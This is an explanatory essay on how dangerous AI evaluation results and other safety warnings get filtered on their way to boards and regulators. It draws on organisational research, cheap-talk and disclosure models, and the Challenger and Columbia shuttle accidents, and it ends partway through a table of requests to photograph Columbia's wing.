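# How safety information is filtered on its way to boards and governments

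## How safety information reaches boards and regulators

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their systems for dangers, and the people who run the tests are usually the first to learn that something is wrong. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and a government can fine a company and, in some places, keep its product off the market. But boards and governments don't run the tests themselves, so they depend on reports that pass through managers, executives and often lawyers first.

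Filtering is any selection or change of information on its way to a board or regulator that makes the report they receive differ from what people lower in the organisation know. It need not be deliberate. Researchers have written about filtering in organisations since the 1950s, focusing mostly on armies, factories and government bureaus. Safety information takes the same route at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

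### Executives, directors and regulators

Executives run a company from day to day and report to its board. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), the board sets strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives. Company law requires directors to take reasonable care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Executives also owe the company loyalty, and they owe the board an honest account of what they are doing.

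Most directors hold no management job in the company. They have other careers, meet a few times a year and read papers that the executives' staff prepare. Schuett points out that these directors rely on the executives for their information, and that the executives may tell them what they want to hear.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, gives a job to another, the agent, who knows more about the job and wants something slightly different. For example, a mechanic who tells a car owner whether the brakes need replacing has seen the brakes and also earns money from the repair. The difference in knowledge is called an information asymmetry. The problem gets worse as this difference grows, as the two parties' interests diverge, and when the principal cannot punish the agent. At a frontier developer, the board is the principal and the executives are its agents.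 The same relationship exists at lower levels, where the chief executive is the principal of the head of safety, who is the principal of a team lead. An executive who misinforms the board may therefore have been misinformed by their own staff.

Regulators, meaning public authorities with a legal power to check companies, are even further removed, because their staff do not work at the company or attend its meetings. They learn from the company's filings, its answers to their questions, and disclosures by employees or journalists. Misconduct is hard to see from outside, and insiders often keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation, as Schuett notes. A regulator may be able to impose penalties that no board can, but a penalty for false reporting deters little if nobody is likely to discover the falsehood.

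### One test result on its way up

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer is six weeks from releasing a model. Its published safety framework sets out how it tests models and which safeguards each level of danger requires. One test has 100 questions about troubleshooting the growth of a dangerous virus. If the model answers more than 50 correctly, the company must add safeguards before release.

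A researcher runs the test with the standard prompt, and the model gets 41 of 100 questions right. She then gives it a search tool and several tries at each question, which is roughly what a determined user would do, and it gets 57. She is unsure of the second score because the margin of error on 100 questions is about ten points either way, so the true score could be below the threshold. Some questions may also have leaked into the model's training data, which would inflate its score. But she had only four days, and a better-equipped tester might get a higher score.

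Her report to the team lead is six pages long. It leaves out about two thousand pages of transcripts and the runs that crashed, which nobody above her needs as long as they can access them. Leaving out the 57 from her second run would be more serious, but she could do it innocently. Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, observes that team members often lack knowledge of the whole project and so cannot tell what has become important. The framework prescribes only the standard prompt, so she may think her second run was a side experiment.

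The team lead combines this result with those of eleven other tests in one table for the head of safety. The lead can leave out details of method and results far from any threshold, but should keep the 57 and the fact that it rests on four days' work. However, the lead may belong to the group that built the model. Developers often evaluate their own models during training, and Schuett warns that their wish to release quickly may lead them, consciously or not, to play down worrying results. The table might then show 41 instead of 57, with the footnote "higher with tools".

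Suppose the score of 57 is kept. The head of safety replaces the table with a single page for the chief executive, recommending a three-week delay to add safeguards. That is enough for the chief executive to decide, provided the page gives the reason for the recommendation and mentions any serious disagreement. A company lawyer who reads the draft may reasonably strike out an engineer's guess about whether the company is breaking the law. But striking out the score because a court might read it would remove the legal risk and also hide the danger. A pause is also expensive, which in Schuett's account gives everyone involved a strong incentive to find the existing safeguards adequate.

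The board committee that oversees safety meets once a quarter and gets half a page. The chief executive can leave out anything that doesn't affect a decision the directors must make or check, but must include the result above the threshold and the head of safety's request for a delay. If the company has since released the model, the directors need to know that too.

Finally, the company sends a summary to a government office. It can withhold trade secrets where the law allows, and it should withhold the questions and answers, which might help somebody grow the virus. But if the summary states that the model "remained below the threshold under the standard protocol", an official who reads that true statement has no reason to ask about the 57.

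As a rough rule, leaving material out at any of these handovers is legitimate if the recipient would make the same decision after seeing it and can still get it on request. The rule is hard to apply because whoever makes the cut has to guess what would change the recipient's mind.

### Conclusions without their evidence

Sending directors everything would not solve the problem. James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a founding work of the field, starts from the limits of human attention. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) summarises the argument: no individual can process all the relevant information or weigh every alternative, so organisations break problems into parts and give information to the people who handle each part. In a chapter of *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (1986), Huber and Richard Daft describe two processes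 that keep the load manageable. Routing sends a message to only a few recipients, and summarising shortens it while keeping its meaning. Barndt sees filtering as part of the job, since organisations expect their members to pass on what others need and hold back the rest. Extra reports can even do harm. Schuett notes that when several checkers report to a board without coordinating, the directors may tire of reading the reports and still miss a risk that no checker covered.

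March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the part of this process in which somebody draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later devoted a chapter of *Organization and Decision* to it. In the invented case, it happens first when the team lead turns six pages into a number, and again when the head of safety turns a table into a recommendation. Whoever receives only the conclusion can ask little except whether its author is trustworthy. The person who draws the conclusion therefore has a good deal of power over the decision, regardless of their formal authority.

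Huber treats replacing a long report with its conclusions as ordinary summarising, and reserves the word "modification" for changes that distort the meaning. The distinction is useful but hard to apply in practice, because a reader would see the same sentence, such as "The model is below the line", whether it fairly summarised strong evidence or distorted weak evidence.

Doubts about the quality of evidence often go missing. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* calls these indirect uncertainty, and distinguishes them from direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself. The researcher's ten-point margin is direct uncertainty, while her worries about leaked questions and four days of testing are indirect. The margin fits into a table cell, but explaining the worries takes a paragraph and probably a conversation. Similarly, Huber reviews research finding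 that people feel surer that they are communicating accurately about tangible matters than about opinions and feelings. It would be unsurprising if the worries were left out first.

Decision-makers who aren't told how strong or weak the evidence is have to guess, and if they guess wrong, the experts have failed them, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. But experts can also report too much uncertainty. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* acknowledges that most policy makers are more comfortable with single undisputed numbers, and says that a long report listing every possible uncertainty is unlikely to inform them any better. It recommends that scientists work out which uncertainties matter most for the decision at hand, which is a desirable form of filtering.

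Rules sometimes require conclusions to be reported without their uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that standardised procedures usually have standard wording for their conclusions, such as "no concern", and tells assessors and communicators to respect any requirement that a conclusion be unqualified. A pass mark in a safety framework can work similarly, because the people who wrote "50 out of 100, standard prompt" decided in advance which of the researcher's doubts would count.

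### The forms filtering takes

An intermediary is anyone who passes on or reshapes a report between its author and the overseer. Intermediaries can filter a report in at least six ways, and the invented test result illustrates each one.

- Omission leaves out something that the overseer needs. The committee's papers contain the 41 and no mention of the 57.
- Softening keeps the fact and reduces its weight. "Over the line" becomes "approaching the line", and a page later "worth monitoring".
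- Delay brings an accurate report too late for anyone to use it. This is often innocent. Anthony Downs, an economist who studied government bureaus, found that slowing down was their most common response to overload, and Huber cautions that outsiders would often struggle to judge whether a particular delay was excessive. Other studies in the same review found people holding messages back because early delivery would weaken their effect.
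- Narrowing the question replaces the question that matters with a smaller one. "Is the model safe to release?" turns into "Did it pass the standard test?", which has a true and reassuring answer.
- Oral reporting leaves no record. The head of safety mentions the 57 to the chief executive in a corridor, and nobody writes it down.
- A false statement gives the overseer something untrue: an executive assures the committee that no version of the test went over the line. All the other forms can operate through true sentences, which makes them harder to prove and easier to commit with a clear conscience.

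Huber ranks face-to-face conversation above every written medium for matters that are still unclear, because the listener can question and correct immediately and can read the speaker's tone and expression. A frightened researcher may convey more in a five-minute conversation than in six pages. But Barndt warns that people in unrehearsed conversations forget points or get drawn on to another topic. They also cut a message short when the boss looks impatient, and months later nobody can establish what the chief executive heard.

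Self-interest explains part of this filtering. After extensive interviews with administrators, Downs concluded that officials reporting to superiors exaggerate whatever is favourable to themselves and minimise whatever is not. Barndt recounts three conditions, set out earlier by Simon, under which people do pass news up: doing so brings them no unpleasant consequences, the superior would find out anyway, or the superior would face embarrassment higher up without it. Researchers later tested these ideas with experiments and formal models. Simon's second condition matters for oversight design, because executives have a reason to tell the board first if it has another way of finding out. Schuett's proposed internal audit function would be one such way, since it would check risk management and report to the board independently of management.

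Small changes to a message also add up without anybody lying. Distortion becomes more likely and larger with each step between a message's source and its final recipient. Huber illustrates this with an order passed down a hierarchy in 1967, when soldiers of the US Army's 1st Air Cavalry Division burned down a hamlet in Vietnam. Division headquarters had ordered that no hamlet be burned on any occasion. The brigade told the battalion to burn none unless it was absolutely convinced that enemy fighters were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought enemy fighters were inside, and the company commander told the troops to burn it.

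### Warnings that arrive and are rejected

A warning can also reach the right person intact and change nothing. Suppose the chief executive reads the whole page, including the 57, decides that leaked questions explain the score, and releases the model. The decision may be bad or defensible, but nobody filtered the information before it reached the chief executive. If the chief executive then keeps the head of safety's recommendation out of the committee's papers, the warning has been filtered, and the directors cannot weigh the objection. Because the same warning can be rejected at one level and filtered at the next, investigators have to establish who knew what, and when, at each level.

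Different information failures need different remedies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* attributes the collapse of Barings Bank to signals that people noticed but did not act on. Improving the formal rules for who reports to whom does little for an organisation that already has the warning and needs somebody with the power and the will to act on it. In the case of the Firestone tyres recalled from Ford Explorers, nobody had all the information needed to see the situation as a whole, so better routing might well have helped. At Enron, people misread the signs because they seemed consistent with what the organisation already believed, and they could have misread even a complete report in the same way.

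Disasters rarely involve only one kind of failure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers' judgments about the launch conflicted with the engineering data, and that NASA's management structure let flight safety problems bypass key managers.

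## Experiments and models of bad news moving up a hierarchy

Psychologists have measured how readily people pass on bad news, and economists have modelled how much a listener can learn from someone reluctant to share it. Their results are relevant to overseers who want to know whether bad news is lost mainly because reporting lines are long or because a few people in key positions hold it back.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

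In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the MUM effect, from "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, volunteers were less willing to pass on news to another person, called Glen, when it was bad than when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the experiment was designed to rule out the obvious explanations. Glen had done nothing to the volunteers beforehand, and they had no working relationship with him, no connection to the news, and no clear reward or punishment to expect for delivering it. Vaswani (2014) reports in a short blog summary that all but one of the volunteers conveyed the message once Glen prompted them.

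Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) describes an experiment that timed the responses of women in 165 pairs as they gave good or bad news to a close friend or a stranger. The women were reluctant to give bad news to friends and strangers alike, and the results best fitted the explanation that they were protecting their own image. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people that found the same reluctance whether the recipient made contact face to face, by text message or by email, which suggests a private worry about upsetting the recipient. The motive matters for the design of reporting channels, because an anonymous hotline protects its user's image but does little for someone who worries about upsetting a colleague.

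The effect also appears outside the laboratory. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned more of the cards with favourable messages, but not in Madrid, and only when the message was important, which is a little worrying. The finders did not know the recipients, so fear of a boss cannot explain the difference.

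### What subordinates leave out

In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published three experiments on what people in organisations pass to superiors, subordinates and peers. Their subjects played managers in a personnel department, and independent judges had marked the important information beforehand. According to Barndt, the subjects passed about 73% of all their information upward and 72% of the important information, which suggests that they did not select it by importance.

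Boyles and Wicker ran two similar experiments for a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology in 1977, with subjects playing roles in research and development projects. In one, subjects passed 54% of all the information and 63% of the important information up the hierarchy. In the other, the figures were 65% and 77%. These subjects did favour important items, but still withheld 23% to 37% of them.

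In every study of trust that Barndt reviews, subordinates who trusted their superior reported more fully. But O'Reilly found in 1978 that people hold back unfavourable information even from a superior they trust. Some researchers found that subordinates who wanted promotion reported less accurately, while others found that ambition had little or no effect.

Participants in a role-play risk neither their jobs nor anyone's safety, so the figures could be higher or lower when the stakes are real. An engineer who fears being fired may say less than a student playing an engineer, while one who thinks people might die may say more.

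### Silence at work

Interviews get closer to real stakes, but they depend on memory and candour. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries including consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) recalled feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss at least once. As reasons, 30% of the sample mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% fear of damaging relationships, 25% a belief that speaking up would be pointless, and 22.5% fear of losing their job or a promotion, which is the only one of these reasons that laws against retaliation address.

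Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. An overseer may therefore be wrong to assume that somebody will speak up if enough people know about a problem.

The 85% includes anyone who had kept quiet about a concern even once, however many others they had raised, so it does not measure the share of warnings that go missing. The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who knew the topic when they volunteered. The issue they mentioned most often was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which is quite different from a dangerous test result.

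NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later work by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who combined a laboratory experiment with surveys of healthcare workers and of employees across many industries. They found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) examined about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company. Managers with more bosses above them passed fewer ideas up, although some economists had predicted the opposite because the bosses could catch any mistakes. In a laboratory follow-up, people passed up far fewer ideas when they thought they had little control over the outcome, while fear of criticism for mistakes made little difference.

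But hierarchy may affect ideas and warnings differently. Kato, Numagami and colleagues (2013), in *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*, surveyed middle managers in 137 business units of 21 companies about both. Units with more layers sent fewer strategic ideas upward, but the number of layers had no significant effect on bad news about operations. The unit head's willingness to listen had no significant effect on bad news either, which casts some doubt on the common advice that managers should simply be more approachable. Heads knew more of the bad news in units where staff followed a formal plan closely and where the head had more influence.

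The managers in this survey thought that the head of their unit knew about 73% of the bad news he or she should know. The match with O'Reilly and Roberts's figure is probably a coincidence. The managers were guessing and could not see what the head had learned from other people.

None of these researchers watched executives report to a board, so the percentages may not apply to boards. Nearly a third of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees attributed their silence partly to inexperience or low rank, reasons a chief executive couldn't give. But a unit head works among the people who know about a problem, while directors visit a few times a year and may not know what to ask. The studies make it plausible that information disappears without threats or a cover-up, but they don't show how much is missing from board papers.

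### Downs's arithmetic

Anthony Downs offered a simple calculation of how much information is lost in a long hierarchy. If information passes through six levels and each level passes on half of what it receives, only 1/64, or about 1.6%, reaches the top. The same calculation with the laboratory figures for important information gives smaller but still large losses.

| Source of the figure | Passed on at each level | Left after six levels |
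|---|---|---|
| Downs's assumption | 50% | 1.6% |
| Boyles and Wicker, lower result | 63% | 6% |
| O'Reilly and Roberts | 72% | 14% |
| Boyles and Wicker, higher result | 77% | 21% |

The calculation treats all information as equally important. Its 1.6% figure measures how much information reaches the top, but an overseer needs to know what kind is missing. If every level dropped the less important half of what it received, the top would get the most important 1/64, which might be about right for a chief executive with an hour to read. The same amount would reach the top if every level dropped the less welcome half, but it would contain no warnings.

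It also assumes that each level decides independently, as if by tossing a coin. Suppose staff send up 64 warnings. If each warning has to survive six independent coin tosses, one arrives on average, and it could be any of the 64. A researcher who sent the same warning up 64 times would have a nearly two-in-three chance of getting it through at least once. Now suppose that all six managers apply the same test, such as dropping anything that might delay a release, and that half the warnings fail it. Then 32 arrive, just as they would with only one manager, and repeating the other 32 would never get them through.

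Real organisations probably fall between these cases. Managers in one company share incentives and a sense of what the boss wants to hear, so their choices are unlikely to be independent. That could be one reason Kato and colleagues found no clear effect of layers on bad news. However, they studied only the route from middle managers to the head of a unit, which is much shorter than the route from a test bench to a regulator.

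Downs's calculation also leaves out people's ability to ask questions. A superior who doubts a summary can ask for more detail, but Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* points out that clarification takes more effort when experts and decision-makers communicate only through formal structures. An easy remedy is to send the full report along with the summary. *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (2022) notes that the reader can then recover whatever the summary wrongly left out. This also limits uncertainty absorption, provided that someone at the top reads the full report.

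### Why a board cannot just correct for optimism

A board that knows its executives always understate a risk by a tenth could add the tenth back, but executives who expect this adjustment will understate by more. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information still gets through in this situation. Their model concerns "cheap talk", in which lying carries no penalty. Frechette (2017) defines cheap talk as communication that the listener cannot verify and for which the speaker has made no prior commitment.

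Suppose a risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the executive knows its value. The board chooses a response from 0 (do nothing) to 1 (cancel the release) and wants it to equal the risk. The executive wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, so one big error adds more loss than several small errors that sum to the same distance.

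The board cannot trust exact reports here. If it believed them, an executive who saw a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get exactly the response he wanted. The board can trust a vaguer report because the executive must then choose between two very different responses, and the milder one may be too mild even for him.

Let the executive say "low" when the risk is below some cutoff *x* and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the board picks the middle of that range, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it picks (1 + *x*)/2. At the cutoff itself the executive must be indifferent between the two reports, so the response he wants there, *x* − 0.1, must lie halfway between the board's two responses:

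*x* − 0.1 = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 0.7.

"Low" therefore covers everything from 0 to 0.7 and gets a response of 0.35, while "high" covers 0.7 to 1 and gets 0.85. An executive who sees a risk of 0.65 wants a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35 than to 0.85, so he says "low". At a risk of 0.75 he wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so he says "high".

With a gap of 0.1, at most two different reports can be credible, because three would need a gap below 1/12, or about 0.083. With two reports, the executive says "high" only above a cutoff of 0.5 + 2*b*, where *b* is the gap. At a gap of 0.25 the cutoff is 1, so the executive never says "high" and the board learns nothing.

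Even with the smaller gap, the board loses a lot of detail. Risks of 0.05 and 0.69 produce the same report and the same response of 0.35. The board's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it could see the risk. The executive's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the board could see the risk, so he would gain from a way to make his reports checkable. The board would do better to let him decide, because its loss would then be 0.01. That only holds if the gap really is 0.1, and a board that has misjudged its executives could lose far more.

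According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, there is always an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone) where the messages carry no information. If the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts, every equilibrium is like this. An executive who would release the model at any level of risk therefore can't reassure a sensible board by talking. Honest reports should be more common than the theory predicts, because it leaves out executives' consciences and the risk of losing their jobs for lying.

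### Chains and parallel routes

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extended the model to chains of intermediaries who each have their own preferences. In equilibria where nobody randomises, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and neither adding intermediaries nor making one more biased ever improves communication.

In the example, suppose the executive's report goes through a company lawyer who also wants a milder response than the board does. If the lawyer hears "high", she expects a risk of 0.85. She can pass the report on and get a response of 0.85, or change it to "low" and get 0.35. The midpoint is 0.6, so she passes it on unless she wants a response more than 0.25 below the board's. Six lawyers who each wanted a response 0.2 below the board's would all pass the report on intact. A single lawyer with a gap of 0.3 would block it from any position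 in the chain, and the board, knowing this, would ignore whatever it heard. This is very different from Downs's account, in which every extra level loses some of the information.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) supports the same conclusion for yes-or-no decisions, using a model in which people commit in advance to how they will report. A few pivotal intermediaries determine how much reaches the top, however many there are in total. In the simplest equilibria, every intermediary passes on everything they receive, because the people below have already fitted the message to what those above will accept. An investigator comparing successive drafts of a report filtered this way might therefore find no edits.

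Intermediaries can sometimes help if their behaviour is partly unpredictable. Suppose a head of product wants a response 0.3 lower than the board does, which is too large a gap for any direct report to be credible. His reports go through a head of safety, who wants a response 0.1 higher than the board does. The formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) yield an equilibrium in which the head of product reports "high" for risks above 0.8 and "low" otherwise. The head of safety passes on every "high" report and changes 37.5% of the "low" reports to "high". Because some "high" reports are now false alarms, the board responds to "high" with only 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "low". This response is mild enough that the head of product is willing to report the worst risks. The benefit is small, as the board's average loss falls from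 0.083 to 0.073. The head of safety does not have to randomise deliberately, because slight uncertainty about how cautious she is has nearly the same effect.

Parallel routes look more promising. In another example from the appendix, two intermediaries are so biased that either one would block the report in a chain. When the sender reports to both at once, both can pass on the truth, because the decision-maker would respond to any contradiction in a way that neither wants. A board could copy this by stopping a release whenever two executives who want it give conflicting accounts of a test. This would work only if the board is willing to carry out the threat and the executives don't agree on a story beforehand.

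*Robust communication on networks* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which the message must get through whatever the intermediaries want, even if one of them misbehaves at each stage. This is impossible when every message has to go through the same person. Companies whose staff report along two lines, such as function and product, can more easily avoid this weak point.

Kato and colleagues' survey gives some reason for caution, because unit heads knew less of the bad news where middle managers knew a larger number of senior people in the unit. The researchers suggest that extra informal contacts may complicate the route upward. People may also assume that somebody else has already mentioned a problem. That assumption is less likely when two people each have a formal duty to report the problem.

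### Evidence that can be checked

The results change completely when the board can verify what it receives. The executive who wants the mildest possible response whatever the risk can't tell the board anything useful by his word alone. In the verifiable case, he has a test result that he can show or withhold but cannot forge, and the board knows he has it.

If the executive shows nothing, the board might first assume an average risk of 0.5. But then anyone with a result below 0.5 would show it to get a milder response, so silence must mean a risk between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Anyone below 0.75 would then show the result too, which raises the average for silence to 0.875, and so on. In the end only the worst possible result stays hidden, and the board takes silence to mean that result. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. It works even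 if the executive has no goodwill, as long as the board notices silence and assumes the worst.

In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that the argument fails if the overseer does not know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody ran the test. Silence could then come from an executive with nothing to show, whose risk is average, or from one hiding a bad result. The board's best response to silence is about 0.59, and the executive can safely hide every result above that. If the probability that a result exists is *p*, the cutoff is (1 − √(1 − *p*))/*p*. Even a board that is 90% sure there is a result will see no result above about 0.76.

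This is how the score of 57 could be left out of the directors' papers in the earlier hypothetical case. The directors expected a score from the standard test but did not know about the second run, so they had no reason to suspect that a result was missing.

A fixed list of required reports, set by a board or by statute, removes this doubt because the overseer knows that each result should exist and can treat a missing one as bad news. But if the duty is only to report any dangerous result, a company can avoid looking for one, and an empty report could mean either a safe model or no test. Requiring the company to run a particular test by a particular date and report the score, whatever it is, prevents this.

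No list can cover dangers that its writers didn't think of. A list also doesn't help much with judgments, such as the researcher's worry that test questions had leaked, because directors can't verify a worry the way they can verify a score. Separate routes to the board are more useful for those. But a list can include a log in which staff enter every test, required or not, before they know the result. The researcher's second run would then have had its own line, and a director who saw no score beside it could have asked for one.

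## NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven people aboard each. In both cases engineers had raised the danger with managers beforehand. Investigators later published their charts, emails and testimony, which make it possible to trace each warning from person to person. The managers who stopped the warnings mostly seem to have believed the flight was safe.

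### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. After earlier flights, engineers had found erosion on the rings and soot that had leaked past them. Since 1982, NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

Approval to launch passed through four levels, starting with Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters. It then went to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally to Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters.

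On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had already warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company was "in jeopardy of losing a flight" unless it put a dedicated team on the problem.

The engineers first spoke to Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. According to testimony published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, two NASA managers understood the call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich's level was his.

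A longer teleconference with 34 participants began at 8:45 p.m. The engineers' main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) and more soot had leaked than on any other flight. Somebody on the line pointed out that soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked far more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

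George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

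In that private discussion Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour of launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would fail. It couldn't, because the data were too thin to prove either that the motor would fail or that the launch was safe.

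At about 11 p.m. Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked for other comments and got none. The lines had been on mute, so the people at Marshall had not heard the engineers' last objections. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept urging Reinartz and Mulloy to delay the launch. Both men had the power to tell Aldrich about the dispute.

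They telephoned Aldrich half an hour later. Mulloy told him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. At five the next morning, they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the matter was resolved. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody above him. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

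Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Thiokol's managers had first replaced a divided opinion with a single recommendation, and Reinartz and Mulloy had then kept the whole discussion from Aldrich. This is closer to models in which a few pivotal intermediaries block a message than to Downs's model, in which information is lost steadily at every level.

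Another warning did reach Aldrich that morning, in a weaker form. Rockwell built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carries the crew, and its managers in California had concluded that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to fly. At the 9 a.m. meeting in Florida, their colleague told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean there was a small additional risk. Ice did not cause the accident. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to demand proof that the launch was unsafe.

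### Concealment or habit

The Commission blamed Marshall's managers for tending to contain serious problems and solve them internally. In July 1985, after an inner seal failed on one flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick and did not mention the O-ring problem. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice in order to accommodate a major customer.

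The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers and managers had found damaged O-rings on flight after flight, analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Each safe return strengthened the case for accepting damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the managers on the night before the launch followed the ordinary rules for settling a technical dispute, and the warning was lost without anyone trying to hide it.

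Both accounts explain why Aldrich heard nothing. They differ over what the managers believed and whether the managers were departing from their usual practice. Much of the testimony on those points supports Vaughan. The Commission itself judged that neither Thiokol's managers nor Marshall's project managers thought the erosion was critical. Boisjoly had accepted a rationale for flying in normal temperatures and presented it on one of his charts that night.

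The records also look more like the result of habit than of a cover-up. Aldrich looked through earlier flight reviews and found that one had discussed O-ring erosion with some figures. A later review referred back to that discussion, and the ones after it reported only another instance that was "not of concern". The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office.

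Even the late-night call to Aldrich fits this explanation. The written launch criteria had an advisory limit for weather in the booster recovery area but none for the temperature of the joints. Mulloy therefore told Aldrich about a threat to some parachutes, but treated a dispute about the crew's lives as a matter for his own level. He discussed that dispute with his centre's director at five in the morning, which he probably would not have done if he had been hiding it.

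The rules did not force the managers to stay silent. Lovingood worked under the same rules and thought Aldrich should know. Aldrich testified that critical problems had to be reported to him and then to Moore, but Mulloy maintained that this problem was already resolved and needed no waiver. Mulloy also testified that everyone up the chain knew about the O-rings from the flight reviews, but the Commission found that this was not true of the reviews for this flight.

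Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the Commission's does, but it is less convincing about Reinartz's decision not to call Aldrich. This testimony does not show that any manager expected the joint to fail and hid it. If Vaughan is right, punishing dishonest managers would have prevented little, because the managers would have honestly reported that the erosion was acceptable, and somebody else would have had to decide what counted as a problem.

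### Three requests for a photograph

Seventeen years later, the danger was insulating foam breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank. Under the original design rules, the tank was not supposed to shed debris, but it shed foam on most flights, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a flight in October 2002 on which a large piece broke off. NASA's film analysts recommended classing the loss as an anomaly, which would have required an explanation or a fix before the next launch. Programme managers classed it as an "action" instead, and let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. The report's chapter *History As Cause* compares the two accidents under a heading that includes Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance".

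Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Film analysts saw the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers made three separate requests for the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the film analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site | On 22 January Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning |
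| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin telephoned a military support office to ask what a request would involve |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the debris | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate | Shack passed on word the next day that the orbiter office was not requesting images |

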